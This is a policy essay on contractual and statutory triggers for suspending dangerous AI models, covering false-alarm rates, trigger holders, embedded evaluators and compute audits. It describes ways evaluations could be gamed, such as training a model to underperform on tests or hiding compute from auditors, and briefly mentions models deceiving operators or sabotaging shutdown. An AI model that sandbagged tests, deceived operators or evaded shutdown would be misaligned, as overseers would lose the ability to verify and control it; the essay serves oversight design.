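The terms differ because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. The parties can end a wrongful suspension after a week, but a wrongful forfeiture takes $16 billion from A at once. Delay matters more for the suspension, because a dangerous model can do harm while lawyers argue, whereas the bond money is already out of A's reach. So the suspension trigger should be quick and easy to satisfy, and the forfeiture trigger should be slower and harder.

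If one finding triggered both, an evaluator with doubts about a test would have to consider the $16 billion at stake before stopping anything, and might well let the model run.

The contract also needs a default in case a certifier misses a deadline. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, for example, United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. For the suspension trigger, the safer default is to stop the model if the evaluator reports nothing. For the forfeiture trigger, a substitute panel could take over while the bank guarantee stays in force, so that neither side gains $16 billion because a panel is slow.

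### Measurements and judgements

The draft uses a count of completed attacks because both sides can check it, but how well that count measures danger is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments uses the example of a "tripwire" capability, the ability to guide a malicious novice to a substantial chance of releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to build the weapon with the model's help, so evaluators mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well hasn't necessarily crossed it.

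A model may also score badly because the testers wrote poor prompts or gave it too few tools, or score well because it memorised similar questions in training. Some company policies add a buffer, so the duty to act begins when tests suggest the capability is near. A buffer reduces the chance of missing a danger but causes more stops for models that were safe.

A reported incident, such as a model breaking into a real company's network, is harder to dismiss than a test score. But by then the harm has happened, and A may be the only party that knows about it. Compute use is easy to meter, but it is weak evidence of whether a finished model is dangerous. It is more useful for the forfeiture trigger, because a suspended model should use almost no compute. Customers would notice immediately if B restarted. A restart by B could reasonably release A from a promise that depended on B stopping too,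 but it would not show that A's model has become safe.

A clause that refers to "unacceptable risk" covers dangers nobody thought to list, such as a model that passes all ten cyberattack tests and then starts deceiving its operators. But A and the evaluator could disagree in good faith about what is acceptable, and an arbitrator would have little basis for a decision. Judgement is probably better used after a measured result has started a short halt, when people can examine the model without its revenue depending on how long they take. The holders could keep a separate stop order for unlisted dangers.

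### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose an auditor checks A each month for secret use of the suspended model. A breaks its pledge in 2% of months, and the check catches 90% of breaches but raises a false alarm in 5% of months without a breach. Over 1,000 months, the check would catch 18 of 20 breaches and raise 49 false alarms in the other 980 months. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, would be real.

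A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's:

| Months with a breach | Alarms that are real, one check | Alarms that are real, two checks agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 39% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

If the bond deters A well, breaches become rarer and the contract moves to a higher row of this table. A larger share of the alarms is then false, and a holder who forfeits the bond on a single alarm will usually be wrong.

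An honest A would care about false alarms before signing. If every alarm cost it the bond, it would have a 26% chance of losing $16 billion during a six-month suspension in which it did nothing wrong. That is an expected loss of about $4.2 billion, compared with about $0.6 billion in capital costs for the same period. Requiring two independent alarms in the same month reduces the expected loss to about $240 million, but the two checks together catch only 81% of breaches. The alarms also may not be independent, because both teams could rely on the same faulty logs. If the second team repeats half of the first team's false alarms and breaches occur in 2% of months, only 40% of double alarms are real.

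Whether to act on an alarm also depends on what each mistake costs. If P is the chance that the event is real, M the cost of missing it and S the cost of a false stop, the trigger should fire when

P × M > (1 − P) × S.

The rule applies to the danger test that starts a suspension. Suppose the test has the same error rates and 2% of tests involve a dangerous model, so P is 27% after one bad result. Stopping A and B for six months costs them about $20 billion in sales, so it is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than about $54 billion of harm from a dangerous model. A one-week stop costs them about $770 million and has to prevent only $2.1 billion of harm. If a second, independent test in that week also goes badly, P rises to 87%, and the full six-month stop is worthwhile if it would prevent more than about $3 billion of harm.

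These thresholds leave out customers' losses, which would raise all of them. A short halt and a retest still look reasonable even when nearly three quarters of alarms are false, but only a much more serious danger would justify an immediate six-month stop.

### Smart contracts and their reporters

A smart contract, a blockchain program that could hold A's bond, would store a code for checking the panel's digital signature. It would pay out as soon as it received a signed finding of breach.

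The program would still rely on the panel for the facts, making the panel what programmers call an oracle. A mistaken report would release the money as quickly as a correct one, and so would a false report signed with a key stolen from the panel. Requiring signatures from several reporters makes theft harder but doesn't protect against an error they all share.

Some blockchain systems let anyone assert a fact by putting down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set time, the program treats the assertion as true; otherwise, the owners of a particular token vote on it. The betting site Polymarket used such a system in March 2025 to settle a market with about $7 million of trading. The market paid out as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, when it had not. Critics blamed one large token owner, who had cast about a quarter of the votes, and Polymarket refused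 to give refunds. If a $16 billion bond depended on a similar vote, A could profit from buying a majority of the tokens whenever they cost less than the bond.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in the summer of 2017 to get money to poor countries quickly in an outbreak. Investors put up $320 million, which they would get back in July 2020 unless a pandemic met the conditions in the contract. A riskier class of $95 million paid 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and a safer class of $225 million paid 6.5 points above it. Another $105 million came from swaps, under which investors took on similar risks for a fee, so the scheme covered up to $425 million.

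Payout depended on the number of deaths, whether the disease had crossed borders, and how long ago the outbreak had begun. These conditions let investors estimate the risk and made an unnecessary payout unlikely, but they also excluded a real disaster. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people. The bonds paid nothing because the contract required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people had died in Uganda.

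The contract would pay out for Covid-19 only if 12 weeks had passed and cases were still growing fast enough. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the 12 weeks didn't end until late March. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide, which made the official calculation, first found that the growth condition had not been met. In mid-April it found that all the conditions had been met. By then Covid had killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. The scheme paid $195.84 million to 64 poor countries. Investors in the riskier class lost all their money, and those in the safer class lost about a sixth. The World Bank abandoned plans for a second issue in 2020 and closed the scheme the following year.

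The contract did settle who would pay and how much. Once the named firm had certified the figures, payment followed without a long legal fight. But a 12-week wait made little sense in a fast epidemic, however precise the conditions. A suspension trigger that required 12 weeks of worsening incidents could likewise work as drafted and still come too late to be of much use. A would take in about $4.6 billion in sales from the model before having to suspend it, and the public would bear the risk throughout.

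### The Credit Suisse write-off

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had issued about 16.5 billion francs of AT1 bonds, a type of debt that a bank can write off in a crisis so that investors absorb losses. On 19 March 2023, as the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over, the financial regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all of these bonds. The bondholders got nothing, although shareholders, who normally lose their money first, received about 3 billion francs' worth of UBS shares.

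The terms of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds provided for a complete write-off after a "viability event". FINMA (2023) argued that extraordinary government support counted as one, and the bank had just received emergency loans with a federal guarantee. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* reconstructs the day from emails that a court later quoted. At 4:24 p.m. the bank urged FINMA not to declare a viability event, arguing that it was short of cash but not of capital. At 8 p.m. the government amended an emergency ordinance to allow FINMA to order the write-off, and FINMA did so at 10:01 p.m.

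About 3,000 bondholders appealed, in some 360 cases. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided the first of these and annulled the order. According to its *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), the contractual event had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's help had only provided liquidity, or cash to pay departing depositors. The court also found that the order lacked an adequate legal basis and held the emergency article unconstitutional.

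Part of the problem was the drafting. Swiss capital rules let FINMA order a write-off when it thinks one is necessary to avoid insolvency, but the bonds' terms also required the usual ways of raising capital to be inadequate or unfeasible. Finews.asia reports that FINMA had approved this narrower wording years earlier. The court also interpreted unclear passages against the side that had drafted them.

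CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a commentary from a banking-law centre in Geneva, criticises the distinction between capital and liquidity as too formal. Depositors were withdrawing their money because they had lost confidence in the bank, and the losses would eventually have reached its capital. That seems right as economics, but investors had bought a contract with specific wording, and a judge could reasonably hold FINMA to it.

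The dispute continues. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the Federal Administrative Court's *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025) put the other cases on hold until that court rules. Switzerland has received at least nine notices of dispute under investment treaties, according to IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026). In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused three investors access to confidential discussions between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026). Frank's *CS-Übernahme* (2026) reports that an appeals court in New York rejected a bondholders' case against Switzerland in July.

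The main appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) discussed a related Supreme Court ruling. The court had upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and found that the lower court had read the law too narrowly. The ruling may encourage FINMA, but it doesn't decide whether the bonds' own trigger occurred.

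The write-off took effect within a day and UBS completed the takeover in June 2023, so the trigger achieved its immediate purpose. More than three years later, it is still unclear whether the write-off was lawful, or what would follow if it was not. CDBF doubts that anyone can revive the bonds, and notes that compensation might be well below face value because the bonds were trading at about 30% of face value just before the rescue.

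A wrongly suspended developer would face a similar problem, since no arbitrator can give back the customers it lost during a six-month suspension. A and B should therefore agree on the remedy when they sign. They might set up a fund that pays a fixed sum for each day of a suspension that an arbitrator later finds unjustified. Liability for unjustified suspensions should be capped, or the evaluator may be afraid to order any suspension.

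They could also ask a legislature to put the power to suspend in a statute. British and EU law already gives authorities the power to write off such bonds and does not require contractual triggers like Credit Suisse's, as Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-down and conversion triggers* explains. A statute would remove the argument over whether the contract allowed the order, but developers could still dispute whether officials had used the power properly.

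### The AGI clause

From 2019, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI included a term that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's revisions. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That reasonably describes an ambition, but two companies could argue for years over whether a given model met it.

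Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion in total. Because this test concerned the ability to earn the profits, the parties could still have disputed a forecast, even though a sum of money looks more objective than a comparison with humans. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some Microsoft executives considered the original clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". OpenAI executives had meanwhile discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

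On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed who would certify AGI and reduced what depended on it. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

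Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the trigger from the revenue payments too. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence, which runs until 2032, became non-exclusive. The revenue payments now run until 2030, subject to a total cap, and Microsoft describes them as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this to be the end of the AGI clause, which nobody had ever tested in a dispute, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

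The companies solved their problem by replacing an uncertain event with dates and a cap. That works for dividing revenue, but a fixed date for suspending a model would be useless if the danger came earlier. A suspension pledge can still set deadlines for tests and consequences for missing them.

Under the AGI clause, Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration of AGI and OpenAI to gain, so each had a reason to challenge a bad decision by the panel. A and B, however, might both prefer the evaluator to find no danger, because either finding affects them in the same way. In that case neither would complain if the evaluator was too lenient, so the evaluator's own incentives would matter more than the panel's did.

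### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out an early five-step design for triggers shared among AI developers. Evaluators test leading models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Other developers receive a notice and pause their own similar models. Researchers then find out why the model failed and add protections, and the developers resume only after meeting a safety threshold. The scheme mostly concerns new models, but it also restricts access to similar ones already on the market, so it is partly a suspension pledge.

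Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a contract with financial penalties and an independent arbitrator. They could all authorise the same auditor to test their models, notify the others of a failure and decide when work may resume. Or a law could require testing and pausing, with a regulator in charge. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor a particularly promising compromise between effectiveness and what developers might accept, and favour a legal requirement eventually. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract, and note that a signatory could decide to pay the penalty and carry on, which a large enough bond is meant to prevent.

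Separate agreements with an auditor may also carry less legal risk than a pact between competitors. If A and B agree directly to withdraw their products, a competition authority might treat this as an illegal restriction of supply. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an outside auditor could pass on notices without the developers discussing their plans with each other, but they don't claim to have settled the legal question.

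Their most useful drafting suggestion is to set a stricter standard for resuming than the one that triggered the pause. A model that triggered a pause might have to pass more tests, and harder ones, before it returned. Otherwise, A could make a small change, barely meet the old threshold and restart with much the same model.

The scheme does not define the terms most likely to cause disputes. Alaga and Schuett set no danger threshold and no measure of when two models are "similar". They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is easy to agree with that statement when nobody has defined "sufficiently".

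Shared triggers also multiply false alarms. If one developer runs a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe model will fail about one month in twenty. If five developers run it and any failure pauses them all, the chance of a false pause is 23% each month and 95% over a year. Requiring a model to also fail a second, independent test with the same false-alarm rate lowers the yearly figure to about 14%. Alaga and Schuett worry that too many early warnings will lead people to take justified ones less seriously. A scheme that mistakenly paused the whole industry every few months would probably be abandoned before a pause was justified.

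### Gaming the trigger

If A's model would be suspended for completing three attacks out of ten, A gains $10 billion in sales by getting the count down to two. It could train the model to fail one task while leaving it just as dangerous in practice. Alaga and Schuett call this problem Goodharting, after the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. They suggest private test questions, some secrecy about methods, and long evaluations with human testers at several stages. The secrecy makes a result harder to contest, so the contract should let an arbitrator see the questions and let the evaluator retire them afterwards.

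A could also submit a safer model than the one it runs. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. The draft contract asks for a digital fingerprint of the weights because comparing fingerprints would expose a substitution. Fingerprints don't reveal extra tools or different instructions, so the evaluator should also test the full system that customers and staff use. The evaluator should choose the prompts and tools, because A has no reason to show how capable its model can be.

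Delaying the test may be easier than cheating on it. A could object to the evaluator's security arrangements or ask for another month to prepare, and each week of delay is worth about $385 million in sales. The contract can remove that gain by requiring suspension whenever the model has no valid test result from the past 30 days. But the most informative tests are slow, since a laboratory study has to recruit people and give them time to work. A quick monthly test could meet this requirement while slower studies run, with their own deadlines and the same penalty for missing them.

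If A could keep the model running while it disputed a certificate, each month of delay would bring in about $1.7 billion, so almost any legal fee would be worth paying. Keeping the model off during the dispute gives A good reason to ask for a quick hearing instead. The evaluator then needs a deadline too, since it would no longer lose money from delay.

Alaga and Schuett warn that developers might dishonestly cause pauses, either to hold back competitors if they are leading or to catch up if they have fallen behind. Suppose a third developer, C, joins the scheme with a weaker model that earns $1 billion in six months. C could deliberately fail a test and trigger a suspension that costs A and B $20 billion between them. Testing A's and B's models separately during the first week would limit the damage, because any that passed could return to service while C's stayed suspended.

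## Auditors, trustees and public agencies as trigger holders

Every trigger depends on somebody to certify the event, order the stop or sign the next permission, and developer A has a strong reason to mislead or replace whoever does it. A good holder can see the facts at first hand, including what A's own researchers run, and is competent to interpret them. It is independent, so neither its income nor its staff's careers depend on A's goodwill. The law protects it if A sues over a stop that costs $55 million a day in sales. It is also willing to act when acting is expensive, which is the hardest quality to judge in advance because a holder may go years without having to make an expensive decision.

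The ratings below are rough, and a well-drafted contract or statute could improve most of them.

| Possible holder | Sight of the facts | Competence to judge danger | Independence | Legal protection | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor that A hires | Good, if A grants access | Good | Weak while A chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract gives | Doubtful, since it may lose the client |
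| Bank trustee | Only the documents it receives | None | Fairly good | Strong | Good on clear instructions, otherwise poor |
| Trust that A creates | Whatever A's management provides | Varies with the trustees | Mixed, since A's owners may be able to change its powers | Fairly good | Mostly untested |
| Government agency | Good, if it has inspectors and subpoenas | Varies with staffing | Free of A's money, open to politics | Strong | Varies with the government |

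### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors usually work for the company they examine, which can hire somebody more lenient next time. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly emissions report by a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly assigned 473 plants to either this system or a new one.

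Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements. Independent technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the auditor's readings, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

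The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when in fact 59% did, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and became more truthful only at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

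Pollution also fell at the plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly 28%, compared with the others. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator could close them or have their water and electricity cut off. In a companion experiment, the same team doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants, but compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections were random and found fewer extreme offenders than those the regulator targeted itself.

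### What a pledge could copy

Suppose an auditor earns $20 million a year from A and expects to keep the contract for five more years if it stays on good terms. Reporting an unwelcome finding would then cost it $100 million. If back-checks expose one false report in five, the penalty for lying has to exceed $500 million to outweigh that loss, which is more than most auditors could pay. Central payment and random assignment instead reduce the incentive to lie, because the auditor no longer has A's business to lose.

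A and its rival B could pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales, and the fund could pay every auditor the same fee for the same work. This is the easiest reform to copy. Assigning auditors at random is harder because few organisations are competent to do the job. Still, if four bodies qualify and A has influence over one of them, a random draw would pick that one a quarter of the time, whereas A would pick it every time if A chose. Each assignment should probably last a year or two, since a new team needs months to learn how A's systems work.

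Back-checks suit the forfeiture trigger well, because a second team can re-examine a random fifth of the first team's log checks, provided A has preserved the logs. They suit the danger test less well. Inspectors can return to a chimney and repeat a measurement, but two careful, honest teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled methods of measurement. An auditor can therefore certify with more confidence that a model is off than that it is safe to turn on.

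To pay an auditor for accuracy, the parties need to know the right answer, which they could arrange by planting violations. With the agreement of B and a few of A's managers, the holder could have the suspended model run briefly at 20 random times during a year, disguised as ordinary work, and count how many runs the auditor found. If the auditor found 18, the holder would have its first real evidence about the chance of detection. The estimate of 90% would be imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%), and someone determined to cheat might hide the model's use better than the people planting the tests.

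*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of leading AI developers disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from the industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

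The Gujarat experiment tested its reforms as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The cheapest may not work by itself.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator, an outsider with access similar to an employee's, is the nearest thing to a resident auditor at an AI developer. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the consulting firm Accenture as the first partner. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had begun work, and that Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio.

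METR's six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In principle, embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and question staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but a trigger holder that sees only finished models would miss most internal use.

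Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding AI evaluation. It and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a suspension could hurt its clients. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits.

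The evaluators can only report, but their right to do so has grown stronger. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders the results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic now cannot veto METR's conclusions.

Anthropic can still remove evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk. That might be enough for a holder acting alone, since it has seen the evidence, but it would not persuade B that A's model had to stop,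 or an arbitrator that the stop was justified. A pledge should therefore let the arbitrator see all the evidence.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If that threshold had been a suspension trigger, the parties would have needed a rule for cases where a crossing was only plausible. A contract could treat such a finding as grounds for a short halt and a second test.

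A month before METR began working inside Anthropic, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. METR's later reports suggest that these ties have not stopped it from speaking out. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. This differs from bank supervision, to which Amodei compared embedded evaluators when proposing them, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

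To become a holder, such a team would need a term that A cannot cut short and control of something the model needs, such as the key to the weights. This role would also make the team a target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a credential for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a thief who took a shutdown key could do far more damage.

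### Seeing that a model has stopped

Six people cannot watch every server, so an auditor also needs records that cover all of A's chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes "verified compute allocation disclosures". A developer would log every job on its chips, with details such as the user, model, time and chip-hours. It would sort the jobs into categories, publish each category's share of the computing, and have an independent auditor verify the result. In the paper's illustration, research to make models more capable takes 64% of the computing, serving customers takes 19%, and idle chips account for 7%.

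Larsen and Dean want developers to move computing away from that research, a shift that raises the customers' share to 51% in their example. The same logs could also show whether a model has been suspended. Entries for that model should fall to zero, for staff as well as customers, and the chip-hours it used before should be logged under an older model, other work or idle time. Matching each log entry to a digital fingerprint of the weights would stop A from running the suspended model under another name.

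The auditor would have to check that the log is complete. Suppose A owns a million chips. In a 30-day month they provide 720 million chip-hours, and the log has to account for all of them. If A reports 7% as idle, that is about 50 million chip-hours, enough to run 70,000 chips all month. The auditor can detect a false claim of this size from power readings, because a working chip draws much more electricity than an idle one.

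Small-scale cheating is harder to find. If the auditor can match the log to the chips and power only to within 1%, A could hide 10,000 working chips within that margin of error, which might be plenty for its researchers. The totals also exclude any chips that A bought through another company. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the scheme, which they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

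Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged that neither of the top two levels was yet feasible. This is another reason to assume a low probability that secret internal use would lead to forfeiture. Compute disclosures would be much better at showing that A had stopped serving customers and moved most of its researchers to other work.

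### Trustees and company trusts

A bank trustee rarely investigates on its own initiative, which is useful when the task is to keep $16 billion safe and pay it out on a certificate. The trustee for an ordinary corporate bond issue mostly follows instructions until the borrower defaults, and it can usually demand protection against its costs before doing anything risky. After the 2008 financial crisis, investors including BlackRock and PIMCO sued six large banks that had served as trustees for mortgage securities, alleging that they had ignored signs of bad loans. The banks generally argued that their contracts did not require them to look for problems. A pledge that relies on a bank to notice a breach would run into the same defence, so it needs someone else to monitor compliance.

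A developer can also create its own trustee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Such a trust is more independent of the developer's revenue than any auditor the developer pays. But the trust's power is over directors, so to halt a model against management's wishes, the trustees would have to replace enough of the board and the new directors would have to give the order. The model would keep running in the meantime.

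The trust's powers can also change. Anthropic called the arrangement experimental, and the terms it described in 2023 allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to alter the trust without the trustees' consent. A young institution may need some way to correct mistakes, but stockholders are the wrong people to have that power over a suspension pledge, because they lose money every day the model is off. A could instead agree that changes to the holder's powers need the consent of B and a public representative, and take effect only after a year, so that A's owners couldn't shorten a six-month suspension by amending those powers after it began.

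A trigger holder may also face too much opposition to use its formal authority. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within a week he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Although the dispute was not about stopping a model, a holder that ordered a six-month suspension would face pressure from the same employees and investors, and from customers as well.

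### Two bills for public holders

Two proposals in Congress would create a government trigger holder. The AI Kill Switch Act is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. By 5 October 2026 it had at least eleven cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and had not received a roll-call vote, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines private auditors with emergency powers for the Secretary of Commerce. The bill number is blank in its 22 July text.

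| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| What must happen first | A serious incident has occurred | The Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, at least provisionally |
| Internal use | No express mention | Expressly covered |
| How long an order lasts | No stated limit | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
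| How the developer can object | Petition within 48 hours; appeal to a court within 60 days | Request a hearing within 10 days; go to court once the order is final |
| Largest daily fine for disobeying | $20 million | $10 million, plus possible prison for wilful violations |

The Kill Switch Act allows an order after incidents that include sabotage of a shutdown, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. A developer would have up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and in that time A's model would bring in about $820 million. A petition does not suspend an order, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The Secretary must verify by audit or inspection that the developer has obeyed. These terms are sensible for stopping a model after harm, but the trigger comes too late for a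 pledge meant to prevent it.

The FRONTIER Act relies on "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The organization would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work would cover internal use. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then order a stop.

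Like Anthropic's evaluators, the verifier can therefore see the facts but cannot halt the model, although its warning goes to somebody who can. The bill adopts part of the lesson from Gujarat by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. The government can also order an extra assessment to check earlier findings, which is close to a back-check. But the developer still chooses its verifier, and the bill does not set up a central fund to pay for the work.

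The FRONTIER Act's fine, like the Kill Switch Act's, is far smaller than A's daily sales from the model. The threat of up to ten years in prison for people who wilfully disobey is probably a stronger deterrent, because A cannot serve the sentence for them.

Orders under the FRONTIER Act also expire unless the Secretary renews them. If the Secretary does nothing, the model may restart, whereas under an expiring permission it would stay off. A six-month suspension would need a provisional order, a final order and at least one renewal, and A could lobby at each stage.

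### For and against a government holder

Unlike a private trigger holder, a government can bind a developer that refuses to sign. If the third developer, C, stays out of the pact between A and B, a statute can still cover it. Officials can also subpoena documents, and A cannot dismiss them or withhold their salaries. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act quoted by Rep. Lieu's office point out that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. They add that a reliable way to do so would help American companies sell AI for riskier uses.

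But agencies can be slow to use their powers against an important company. The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX killed 189 people in October 2018. That December, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had the expertise and legal authority to ground the planes, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA had for years let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's planes.

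A government might also use the power too readily. An official could threaten to suspend a model because its developer had criticised the administration, or because a competitor had better political connections. The threat could work even if no order followed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can keep a model off for 45 days, costing A about $2.5 billion in sales, and during that time courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. Later safeguards are stronger. The Secretary must give reasons for a final order, publish it, notify Congress, and prove the case if A asks for a hearing.

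To prevent informal pressure, the bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. As drafted, it would let another law authorise such a restriction only if that law expressly referred to this section of the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, A might argue that a Homeland Security order based on such a risk was unenforceable.

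Governments change, and they may want a model to keep running because their own agencies depend on it. The parties to a private pledge could therefore adopt a split-authority rule, under which an agency could halt A's model alone but would also need signatures from private holders to restart it. An official could still misuse the power to halt the model to punish A, but could not restart it as a favour to A without the private holders' agreement.

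### How a holder loses its power

Even without bribes, capture can gradually make a holder ineffective, as its staff come to share A's view of what is reasonable or hope to work at A. For a small evaluator, access may matter as much as money, since it would lose much of its standing in the field without its place inside A. Cooling-off periods, fixed terms and a second evaluator that never works in A's offices all help.

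Dismissing the holder is quicker, and without contractual limits A could do it during a danger test, leaving nobody to receive the result. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of federal AI legislation, which could stop developers from deciding whether to keep them. Until such a law passes, a contract can allow A to remove the holder only for misconduct and with an arbitrator's agreement, and can let the old holder keep its powers until a successor takes over.

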